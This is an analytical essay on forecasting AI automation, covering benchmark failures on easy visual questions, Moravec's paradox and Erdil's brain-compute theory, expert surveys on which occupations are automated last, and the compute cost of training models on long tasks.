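Language models also fail at things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers built each family from a question that most people could answer but that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore exaggerate how often models fail at simple questions in general.

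The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent on the strictest measure, which requires a model to answer all four variants in a family correctly across repeated attempts. All five scored 100 percent on Kelly and colleagues' most lenient measure, which credits a model's best attempts.

Errors cluster in particular families. Passing a family takes at least eight correct answers, so a model that was right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pass at most 78 percent of families, below the actual score of 86 percent. Many of the families where errors cluster involve images. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 percent of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds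 that misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31 percent and miscounted objects for 23 percent.

Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy. A model that sometimes answers such a question correctly may only need a way to catch its errors, but one that never does needs better training.

Both problems can appear at once. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares 13 models on a simpler and a compound version of the same tasks. Every model solved fewer tasks on the compound version, even when only its best attempt counted. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time grew from 9 percentage points to 27. Small error rates matter even more in long projects, where one mistake can spoil the steps that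 follow.

### Whether ability includes reliability

The results of Humanity's First Exam depend on what counts as being able to do a task. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) distinguishes a model's "maximum capability", the share of questions it answers correctly in at least one wording, from its "reliable capability", the share it answers correctly in every wording. On a similar distinction, the five best models in Humanity's First Exam can do all the families of questions by the looser standard, but only six in seven by the stricter one.

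Davidson's definition already requires some reliability, because organisations must find it profitable to hand the task over. The reliability they need depends on what mistakes cost. If a machine saves $20 each time it does a task, it breaks even at one error in ten when a mistake costs $200, and at one in 100,000 when a mistake costs $2 million. Making the error rate 10,000 times lower would take eight orders of magnitude more compute if α were 0.5 and a larger model were the only way to reduce errors.

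A reliability requirement therefore tends to widen the compute gap. AI can reach 20 percent of wages through tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, but full automation includes surgery, driving and air traffic control. The requirement has a limit, because people make mistakes too. If the standard is the error rate that employers and the public accept from a competent person, no task requires perfection, and Waymo's cars already appear to have a lower error rate than that on city streets. Regulators may demand more of machines than of people, but that is a political choice, like a law that reserves a job for humans.

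It seems right to count reliability, since AI that needs supervision on a task doesn't fully automate it, but forecasters have to apply the same standard at both ends of the gap. If they judge AI that can automate 20 percent of tasks by its best attempts, and AI that can automate all of them by whether it can work unsupervised, they will find a wide gap even if the last tasks are no harder than the first.

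## Moravec's paradox and the order in which tasks fall to machines

Language models' failures on simple picture questions are an example of Moravec's paradox, the older observation that machines do well at many tasks people find hard, such as logic and mathematics, and badly at many they find easy, such as seeing and walking. If this holds across the economy, forecasters can use it to guess the order in which AI will take over tasks, including which will come last.

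### Moravec's claim

Hans Moravec, whose flooding landscape Davidson borrowed, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who disputes the paradox, quotes this passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, along with Moravec's evolutionary explanation. Moravec argued that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement contain a billion years of experience of the world. He thought abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and that it only seems hard because people have not yet mastered it.

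In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that early reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. But when laboratories attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. He argued that people had overlooked their own skill at such tasks because everyone has it.

Moravec expressed the difference in terms of compute. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Taken literally, this means that handling objects requires a million times more compute than proving theorems. These estimates are for inference compute, not training compute.

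Later events suggest that the compute needed to run a robot was not the main obstacle. Moravec thought a billion operations per second would be enough for the first general-purpose robots, which he expected between about 2000 and 2010. He imagined them cleaning bathrooms and cooking meals from fresh ingredients. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the retina with computer-vision programs and estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. A single AI chip can now do about that much arithmetic or more. Yet DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reported in December 2026 that robots were only then learning to fold towels. Robots must have lacked something else, perhaps training compute, algorithms, data or better hands.

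### Erdil's version

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thought that Moravec's explanation was incomplete because basic communication also evolved long ago, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), he rebuilt the argument from estimates of what the brain computes.

He first compared the size of the genome with the brain's storage capacity. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and if each one stores a byte, they hold 100 terabytes. The three billion base pairs of human DNA hold less than a gigabyte, over 100,000 times too little to list the strength of every connection. Genes can therefore specify only the brain's general layout, the way it learns and some basic instincts. Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1998, noting that an insect's genome, unlike a human's,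 is large enough to specify how its roughly 100,000 neurons connect.

Erdil concluded that evolution is more like the research that finds a good neural network design and training method than like the training itself, which corresponds to a person's own experience. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times per second and does roughly one operation each time, so the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Over the billion or so seconds before the age of 30, a person therefore uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP for learning, a range centred on Cotra's estimate. Grok 4's training run used between 50 and 5,000 times as much compute.

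Epoch AI attributes differences in performance to compute, data and algorithms. Erdil argued that leading AI systems already match or exceed the brain in compute and learn from far more data. If so, the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks that people still do better. Its algorithms are not better for every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them.

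The brain's lead over machines should be largest in abilities that natural selection has favoured strongly and for a long time, such as perception and movement. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to qualify. Communication is old, but being good at it is little use to an animal whose companions are not, so selection for it was weak until human culture began to develop quickly. This helps explain why Moravec's landscape was wrong about social interaction. He placed it on the high peaks beside locomotion and hand-eye coordination, but fluent chatbots arrived well before capable household robots.

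Erdil's last step is to argue that people should differ little in the skills that evolution has refined, which gives a way to recognise those skills. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks muscle control is harder than language, and language harder than chess. People tend to rank them the other way round because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo everyone else. Erdil predicts that AI will take over a task earlier if the best people are far better at it than the median person after equal training.

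He offers this as one signal among many, and it can mislead. People also perform similarly on work that follows a fixed procedure, but that work is often easy to automate.

### What the order implies for the compute gap

Skilled manual work is the only one of the usual candidates for the long tail that Erdil's theory clearly supports. He expects AI to take over the abstract parts of research early, even though few people can do them. If he is right, how hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the tail.

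Skilled manual work is also a substantial part of the economy, since perception and dexterity matter throughout construction, agriculture and maintenance. If all of that work needed far more compute than desk work, Davidson's landscape would have a broad plateau at the top. The gap would then be wide because of a large group of tasks rather than a thin tail.

The theory also does not give the height of that plateau. Suppose a lifetime's learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. If the brain's algorithms for handling objects are 1,000 times as efficient as AI's, a developer who relied on compute alone would need 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice what Grok 4 used. If they are a million times as efficient, the developer would need 10³⁰ FLOP. Handling objects could be automated last in both cases, but the compute gap would differ by a factor of 1,000.

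A shortage of good algorithms widens Davidson's gap only if AI can make up for it with extra computation. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, expects the first human-level systems to compensate with more compute in both training and use, but he doesn't estimate how much more.

He was very uncertain how much compute it would take to find algorithms as good as the brain's. He estimated that AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total, and that physical limits cap evolution's computation at 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He spread the probability of success evenly across the orders of magnitude between these two estimates. With a thousandfold increase in cumulative compute by 2030, this gave about a 20 percent chance of success, which he halved to allow for errors in the model. He thought the chance of human-level AI by then was higher, because developers can also compensate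 for worse algorithms.

A shortage of data could explain the same order. Erdil's claim that AI learns from more data than people do is convincing for text, but much less so for physical skills. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), points out that nobody posts instructions online for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. The company attributes the paradox to scarce data, and its robots did much better when their models had first trained on a lot of robot experience. If data is the main obstacle, manual work could be automated last even if it needs no more training compute than office work.

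### Whether the paradox is true

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. AI researchers instead draw on the tasks that interest them. They pass over many tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts. The remaining tasks are hard for one and easy for the other, so they seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines.

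Benchmarks built from tasks that people find easy can't refute this objection. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with six- and seven-year-olds on elementary visual tasks and presented the children's large lead as validation of the paradox. On *BabyVision*, a similar test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7, against 94.1 for adults. The best of eight models on *HumanSightBench* solved 65.6 percent of the questions within three attempts. These results confirm that some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI, which Narayanan does not deny.

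Broader tests mostly find that the same tasks are hard for people and models. In *HUME* (2025), the correlation between human and model performance across 19 combinations of text task and language averaged 0.52. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) also found a positive correlation across six cognitive tasks for children, which tended to be stronger for larger models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on long computer-use tasks. Of the tasks rated hard for people, 76 percent were also hard for the agents, compared with 57 percent of the medium tasks and 44 percent of the easy ones.

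The exceptions are largely perceptual. Models in LEVANTE-bench were very weak at mentally rotating objects, and many OSWorld tasks that are easy for humans remained hard for agents because they required seeing and interacting with the screen. *CogToM* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what other people think and perceive, found that model accuracy was in line with agreement between human experts on most kinds of question, but questions about what someone can perceive were among the main outliers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers to visual reasoning questions by cause, and attributed 53 percent to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. Perceptual errors are to be expected on visual questions, so this split is weak evidence about work in general.

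Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) come closest to Narayanan's proposed plot in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five types, and roughly measured difficulty by the time people took and the amount of text the models generated while reasoning. Within a single type, such as sudoku, people and models tended to agree on which puzzles were harder, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles took people the longest and the models the least effort, while mazes took the models the most effort and were easier than average for people.

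So people's sense of difficulty may be a good guide within one kind of task but a bad one across kinds. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only five types of puzzle and the reversal depends heavily on two of them. Wang and colleagues also chose puzzles that both people and models could reliably solve, which excludes anything hard for both.

On this evidence, Narayanan is right to reject the popular slogan that what is hard for people is easy for AI. Moravec's narrower claim about perception looks better supported. None of these tests involves physical movement or a representative sample of paid work, so the paradox remains untested for the economy as a whole.

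Some of the tasks that Narayanan says researchers ignore matter little for the compute gap, because employers stop paying people for tasks that machines do easily and cheaply, and seldom pay for tasks that nobody can do. But paid work still includes tasks that are hard for most people and perhaps for AI too, such as running a large company, and Moravec's paradox is least helpful for these.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may depend on older abilities, in which case AI could not master it without them. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in narrow settings with complete rules. Narayanan suggests that progress depends more on whether a machine can get quick, accurate feedback, as it can in chess but not in legal argument. AI has since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which shows that advanced reasoning did not require human-level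 perception and movement. But a proof can be checked, so this success fits Narayanan's explanation as well as Erdil's.

Narayanan's best historical example is computer vision. People cited it as a case of Moravec's paradox until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, and he attributes the delay to the need for graphics chips. A lack of compute does seem to have been a large part of what made this task hard, and progress came quickly once the compute was available.

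### An index built on the theory

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's theory to the US labour market. Three language models rated about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They gave each task 0, 1 or 2 points on four factors, with more points for tasks that should be easier to automate:

- **Performance variance:** how much workers with the same training differ in their results.
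- **Data abundance:** how many digital examples of the task exist.
- **Tacit knowledge:** how little the task depends on skill that people can't easily put into words.
- **Algorithmic gap:** how small an advantage the human brain has.

Schaal averaged the ratings across the four factors and three models, giving an occupation's core tasks double weight. Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed groups, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed.

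The index has a correlation of 0.72 with a 2024 measure by Eloundou and colleagues of whether language models could halve the time a task takes. Schaal reports that it correlates negatively with three indices that predate modern language models, by Frey and Osborne, Felten and colleagues, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The index is also negatively related to Webb's patent-based measures of exposure to software and robots, but positively related to Webb's measure for AI.

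These correlations do little to confirm the theory. Schaal instructed the models to give tasks that need significant physical manipulation 0 points for the algorithmic gap, and used plumbing repairs as an example. Manual work therefore ranks low partly because of the instructions. Schaal acknowledges that examples in the instructions may have influenced the ratings. The measure by Eloundou and colleagues concerns software that cannot handle objects, so it would tend to correlate with any index that ranks desk work above manual work.

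The result also depends on how the factors are weighted, because tacit knowledge works in the opposite direction from the other three. The index's points have no unit, so the difference between a graphic designer, near the top, and a rigger, at the bottom, could represent one order of magnitude of compute or ten.

### Erdil's predictions in 2026

In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would take over much of mathematics, science, software engineering and digital art before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He also expected it to do substantial parts of senior management, though he thought people would keep the top jobs for social and legal reasons.

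*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) is the most systematic review of what robots could do by February 2026. It found that most tasks involving handling or assembling objects were still confined to the laboratory.

| Work | Erdil's prediction | Evidence by 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Early | AI has solved long-standing open problems, as Wang and colleagues note | Yes |
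| Software | Early | Davidson now expects full automation of AI research, which includes much programming, sooner than he did | Yes, so far |
| Digital art | Early | Image generation was already a prominent ability in 2025, according to Erdil | Partly; ability is not replacement |
| Parts of management | Early | An AI-run online shop that Anthropic tried out had mediocre results, according to Schaal | Unclear |
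| Mechanics, plumbers, surgeons | Late | No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case, according to Rivière and Denain | Yes |

Erdil's predictions have held up fairly well, but this was an easy test because, when Erdil made them, language models could already write code and solve mathematical problems, while household robots could do little. The contrast remained in September 2026, when Newman (2026) wrote in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that nearly all visible AI progress was in knowledge work and that robotics had no equivalent of ChatGPT.

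Driving fits the theory less well. It relies heavily on perception, yet Waymo's cars already carry passengers without a driver. Rivière and Denain also found that warehouse robots reliably pick up thousands of kinds of object. Companies can arrange a warehouse around its robots, but not a customer's kitchen or a building site. How predictable the surroundings are may matter as much as how long a skill has been evolving.

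Tasks that are automated late may still follow soon after the others. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 everyday challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, though by the company's count its robots succeeded in about half of their attempts.

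## Which occupations experts expect AI to automate last, and why

Erdil derived his order of automation from a theory about the brain. Other forecasters have asked AI experts which jobs machines will take over last, and when.

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at the University of Oxford published an influential early estimate of which occupations are most exposed to automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgments and applied it to 702 US occupations. The model used nine job characteristics, chosen to represent three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. It put 47 percent of US employment at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Telemarketers were among the most exposed workers,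 and recreational therapists were the least exposed.

The whole ranking depends on those 70 judgments, and other people judge differently. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh asked a wider group about the same occupations, and experts in AI and robotics thought fewer of them were at risk than non-experts did.

Two of the bottlenecks match the usual candidates for the long tail, skilled manual work and original research, but Frey and Osborne didn't estimate the compute needed to automate either. Since then, AI has solved open problems in mathematics, while robots, though common in factories and warehouses, still lack a person's general dexterity with unfamiliar objects. Chatbots can now do some tasks that require social skills, though caring for a patient takes more than conversation.

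### The order in AI researchers' forecasts

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked about four occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. An occupation counts as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts also asked separately when AI will be able to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

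*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers gave even odds that AI could drive a truck by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. They expected AI to be able to do mathematics research later than surgery, and their own job, AI research, later still.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. The surveys called a task "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, which is close to Davidson's "readily". In 2023 the respondents expected all but six of 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. The tasks they expected to take much longer included proving publishable theorems and wiring a house. They also expected the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher to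 be automated much later.

Some of the order shifted between surveys. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, but an earlier date for AI researchers. According to AI Impacts, the date for AI researchers became about 25 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift in order brought the forecasts closer to Erdil's.

### Every task and every occupation

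AI Impacts also asked one group of respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two groups' answers differed by about 70 years or more in each of the three surveys that Grace and colleagues compare.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
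|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Both questions concern the last work to be automated, one in terms of tasks and the other in terms of occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task, there is little left in any job that a person could do better. Even deciding what to do next is a task that employers pay for. A very hard last task would delay both dates, and the gap between them would not measure how much harder that task was than the rest. The gap is therefore not evidence of a long tail in which a few jobs take generations longer to automate.

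Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they suspect the wording. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the people asked about occupations gave a date for all jobs, they estimated when the four specific jobs could be automated. They then named a job that would be "among the final ones to be fully automatable" (AI Impacts, 2022) and estimated a date for it too. Picturing an especially difficult job may well lead someone to give a later date for all jobs.

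Wording also changed the 2023 survey's forecast of when machines would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task. The combined answer was 17 years away when AI Impacts asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and 34 years away when it named years and asked for the chance in each.

Respondents may also have considered whether people would adopt AI, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility and to ignore any advantage of being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. The word "occupation" brings to mind licences, unions and customers more than "task" does. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed the strange implication that AI would do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations before the last job became automatable. He considered whether respondents expected people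 to bar AI from some jobs, in which case part of the 70 years would reflect expected political restrictions rather than technical difficulty.

A reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the two questions and estimates a 20 percent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The 55 years between those dates reflect uncertainty about when a single event will happen, not a tail of hard jobs.

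### Forecasts for 90 and 99 percent of tasks

To estimate the compute gap, it is more useful to ask when AI will be able to do various shares of all work. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 this question. The median answers were that machines could already do 21.5 percent of the tasks people are paid for, and would be able to do 40 percent in five years, 60 percent in ten, 90 percent in 25 and 99 percent in 50.

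These answers describe a long tail. Going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks automated takes 25 years, as long as going from 21.5 to 90 percent. After the first decade, the medians imply that machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Korinek and Suh's Pareto curve also produces a constant rate when compute grows exponentially.

But converting the answers into compute gives an implausible result. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, 50 years would mean a gap of 25 orders of magnitude, whereas Davidson's best guess is four. Respondents probably expected slower growth or obstacles other than compute, or picked round numbers. They also disagreed with Davidson about the starting point. They estimated that machines could already do a fifth of paid tasks in 2018, whereas Davidson's market-based estimate in 2023 was below 1 percent of cognitive tasks.

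A more recent survey leaves out many of the tasks that AI might automate last. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the project asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, a system had to be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could fall short on a tenth of the non-physical tasks in each job and cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

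The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume the event happens before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' probability would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s, if it rises steadily between the published points.

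These dates are late for a definition that excludes manual work and the hardest tenth of each desk job. Either the experts think the obstacles extend well beyond a thin tail of hard tasks, or they expect progress to be slow in general. A single date isn't enough to tell which, so it would help to ask the same experts when AI will meet the standard in a fifth of these occupations.

### Reasons for a late date

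A forecaster might place a job last because machines will do it badly, because they will cost too much, because the law will reserve it for people, or because customers will want a person. Only the first reason can widen Davidson's gap, and only where more training compute would help. The definitions treat the four reasons differently:

| Reason for delay | AI Impacts, every occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, non-physical occupations |
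|---|---|---|
| Capability | Counts for every part of the job | Counts, but AI may fail at a tenth of tasks |
| Cost | Counts if the machine is not cheaper than a person | Counts only above five times the cost of a person |
| Law | Respondents should ignore it | Not among the criteria |
| Preference for people | Respondents should ignore it | Not among the criteria |

An AI lawyer that did excellent work at three times the cost of a human lawyer would meet the institute's cost limit but fail AI Impacts' test. Cost matters more for surgeons and electricians, because a machine that replaces them needs a robotic body. A late forecast for surgeons could therefore reflect expensive robots as easily as a shortage of training compute.

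Secrecy could also cause a delay under the institute's definition, which requires the system to be on sale. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they do, a system could be technically capable enough to meet the definition for some time before it goes on sale.

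In the interviews, academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. The company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they have more reason to believe in what they are building.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Actual progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario chosen to show very fast progress.

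| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32 percent by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by end of 2025 |
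| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | None by late 2026 (most forecasters) | None |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces its newest survey, which is the source of the first forecast. The expert panel had been less pessimistic, giving a 60 percent chance in 2025 that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights, which amounts to expecting a long tail within mathematics.

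Forecasters also struggled to predict the time horizon, which the evaluator METR uses to measure how long a software task can be, in human working time, before an AI model's success rate drops below a set level. The longest horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

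Most of these forecasting errors were about how fast AI would progress. Todd had assumed that the faster progress seen since 2024 might partly revert to the older trend, and it didn't. If AI can do all the tasks sooner than expected, the forecasts could still be right about how the tasks compare in difficulty.

The mathematics forecast also got the order wrong. In 2016, researchers placed advanced mathematics decades after truck driving, but AI reached advanced mathematics first. Their date of 2027 for truck drivers now looks too early, because Waymo's cars are barred from California's freeways a month before that year begins. Erdil would predict this kind of mistake from people who judge how hard a task is to automate by how few humans excel at it.

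The errors seem larger for tasks that researchers expected AI to do later. In 2016, they predicted that AI would write good high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT could do so in late 2022, after about two-thirds of the predicted time. The major mathematics result took 21 months, about 6 percent of the predicted 29 years.

But this comparison is biased toward tasks that AI automated earlier than forecast, because a forecast for 2053 can't prove too optimistic until that year has passed. We can judge the forecast for mathematics now because AI has already succeeded at mathematics. The forecasts for surgery and house wiring are still unresolved and could prove too optimistic.

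## Long projects and the cost of learning from them

Time horizons have grown faster than forecasters expected, which is relevant to projects that last months or years, since these may also belong to the long tail. The argument that such projects need far more compute is that if a model gets no feedback until a project ends, the developer must run the whole project for each round of feedback.

### One lesson per project

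The argument comes from Cotra's biological anchors report, which estimated the cost of training as a product:

training compute = compute per second of work × training horizon × number of lessons

The training horizon is how long the model must act before it gets feedback. A "second" here means the amount of work a person does in a second, however fast the computer runs.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a model uses 10¹³ FLOP for each second of work and needs 10¹¹ lessons. With feedback every second, training takes 10²⁴ FLOP. With feedback once a year, it takes about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, because a year has about 30 million seconds. That is 7.5 orders of magnitude more compute, an increase that would take 15 years if effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year.

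Cotra considered training horizons from one second to about 30 years and gave the most weight to a middle range, from about 17 minutes to 12 days, so she did not assume that AI would need year-long lessons to transform the economy. Davidson counted the training horizon among his nine factors, but his best guess for the whole gap, four orders of magnitude, is smaller than the full multiplication. Only his upper figure of eight orders of magnitude is large enough to include it.

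The training horizon differs from METR's time horizon, which measures how long people take to do the tasks that a trained model can complete. A language model trained to predict text gets feedback at every word, so its training horizon is less than a second, yet it may be able to finish a task that takes a programmer a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon also differs from the time a model spends working. The multiplication argument works only if a longer time horizon requires a longer training horizon.

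### Ways to learn sooner

Epoch AI rejects the objection that a model can learn long work by learning its short steps separately. It argues that each step depends on what came before, and that it is hard to work out which of many steps caused a bad result. At the extreme, the objection implies that AI able to do every one-second task could run the whole economy, which Epoch AI calls absurd.

Under METR's definition of a task, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

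Projects also produce feedback before they end, such as when a program crashes or an experiment contradicts the plan. If a useful signal arrives every day instead of once a year, the training horizon shrinks 365-fold, which removes 2.6 of the 7.5 orders of magnitude. An hourly signal removes 3.9. Early signals can mislead, though. A product may pass all its tests and then fail because nobody wants it.

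The strongest objection is that skills learned on short tasks transfer to long ones. In the example above, all 10¹¹ lessons last a year. Suppose instead that the model learns from 10¹¹ one-second lessons and then needs only 10,000 year-long ones, because it can already write, plan and check its work. The long lessons use about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as the short ones, and the total is almost eight million times lower than if every lesson took a year. People seem to learn this way. Nobody completes more than a few dozen year-long projects in a career, so most of what a person knows about running them must come from quicker feedback.

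More compute can't speed up the remaining year-long lessons if their outcome depends on customers or crops. The model has to wait for that outcome unless a developer can simulate it well.

### Small errors over a long task

Long tasks also give a model more chances to fail. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Success then decays exponentially, like a radioactive substance:

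success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and only 0.4 percent of eight-hour ones. To succeed 99 percent of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of less than a minute.

In this model, a tenfold longer time horizon requires a tenfold lower failure rate. If failures fall as a power of compute with α at 0.5, the illustrative value used earlier for edge cases, each tenfold increase in the horizon takes 100 times as much compute. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours would then take 6.6 orders of magnitude more compute. Compounding errors could therefore make the gap nearly as wide as in the multiplication argument, even if every lesson were short.

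METR fits a different curve, in which success falls more gradually as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β (beta) sets how steeply success falls. The table compares the two curves at β = 1 for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84 percent | 80 percent |
| 1 hour | 50 percent | 50 percent |
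| 2 hours | 25 percent | 33 percent |
| 8 hours | 0.4 percent | 11 percent |
| 40 hours | One in a trillion | 2.4 percent |

The choice of curve matters little for ranking models. The two curves gave closely matching rankings in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. But the choice matters a great deal for long projects, as the bottom rows show.

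Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. It succeeds at 47 percent of one-hour tasks and 44 percent of two-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 47 percent at one hour would give 22 percent at two. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but it appears to decline because almost all the long tasks the agent completes are from the easier half.

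Zhao compared repeated runs of the same tasks. In METR's original data, runs by five leading models agreed with each other more than they would if the failure rate were constant or declining, given several assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the later data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Either failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, or human working time is only a loose measure of how hard a task is.

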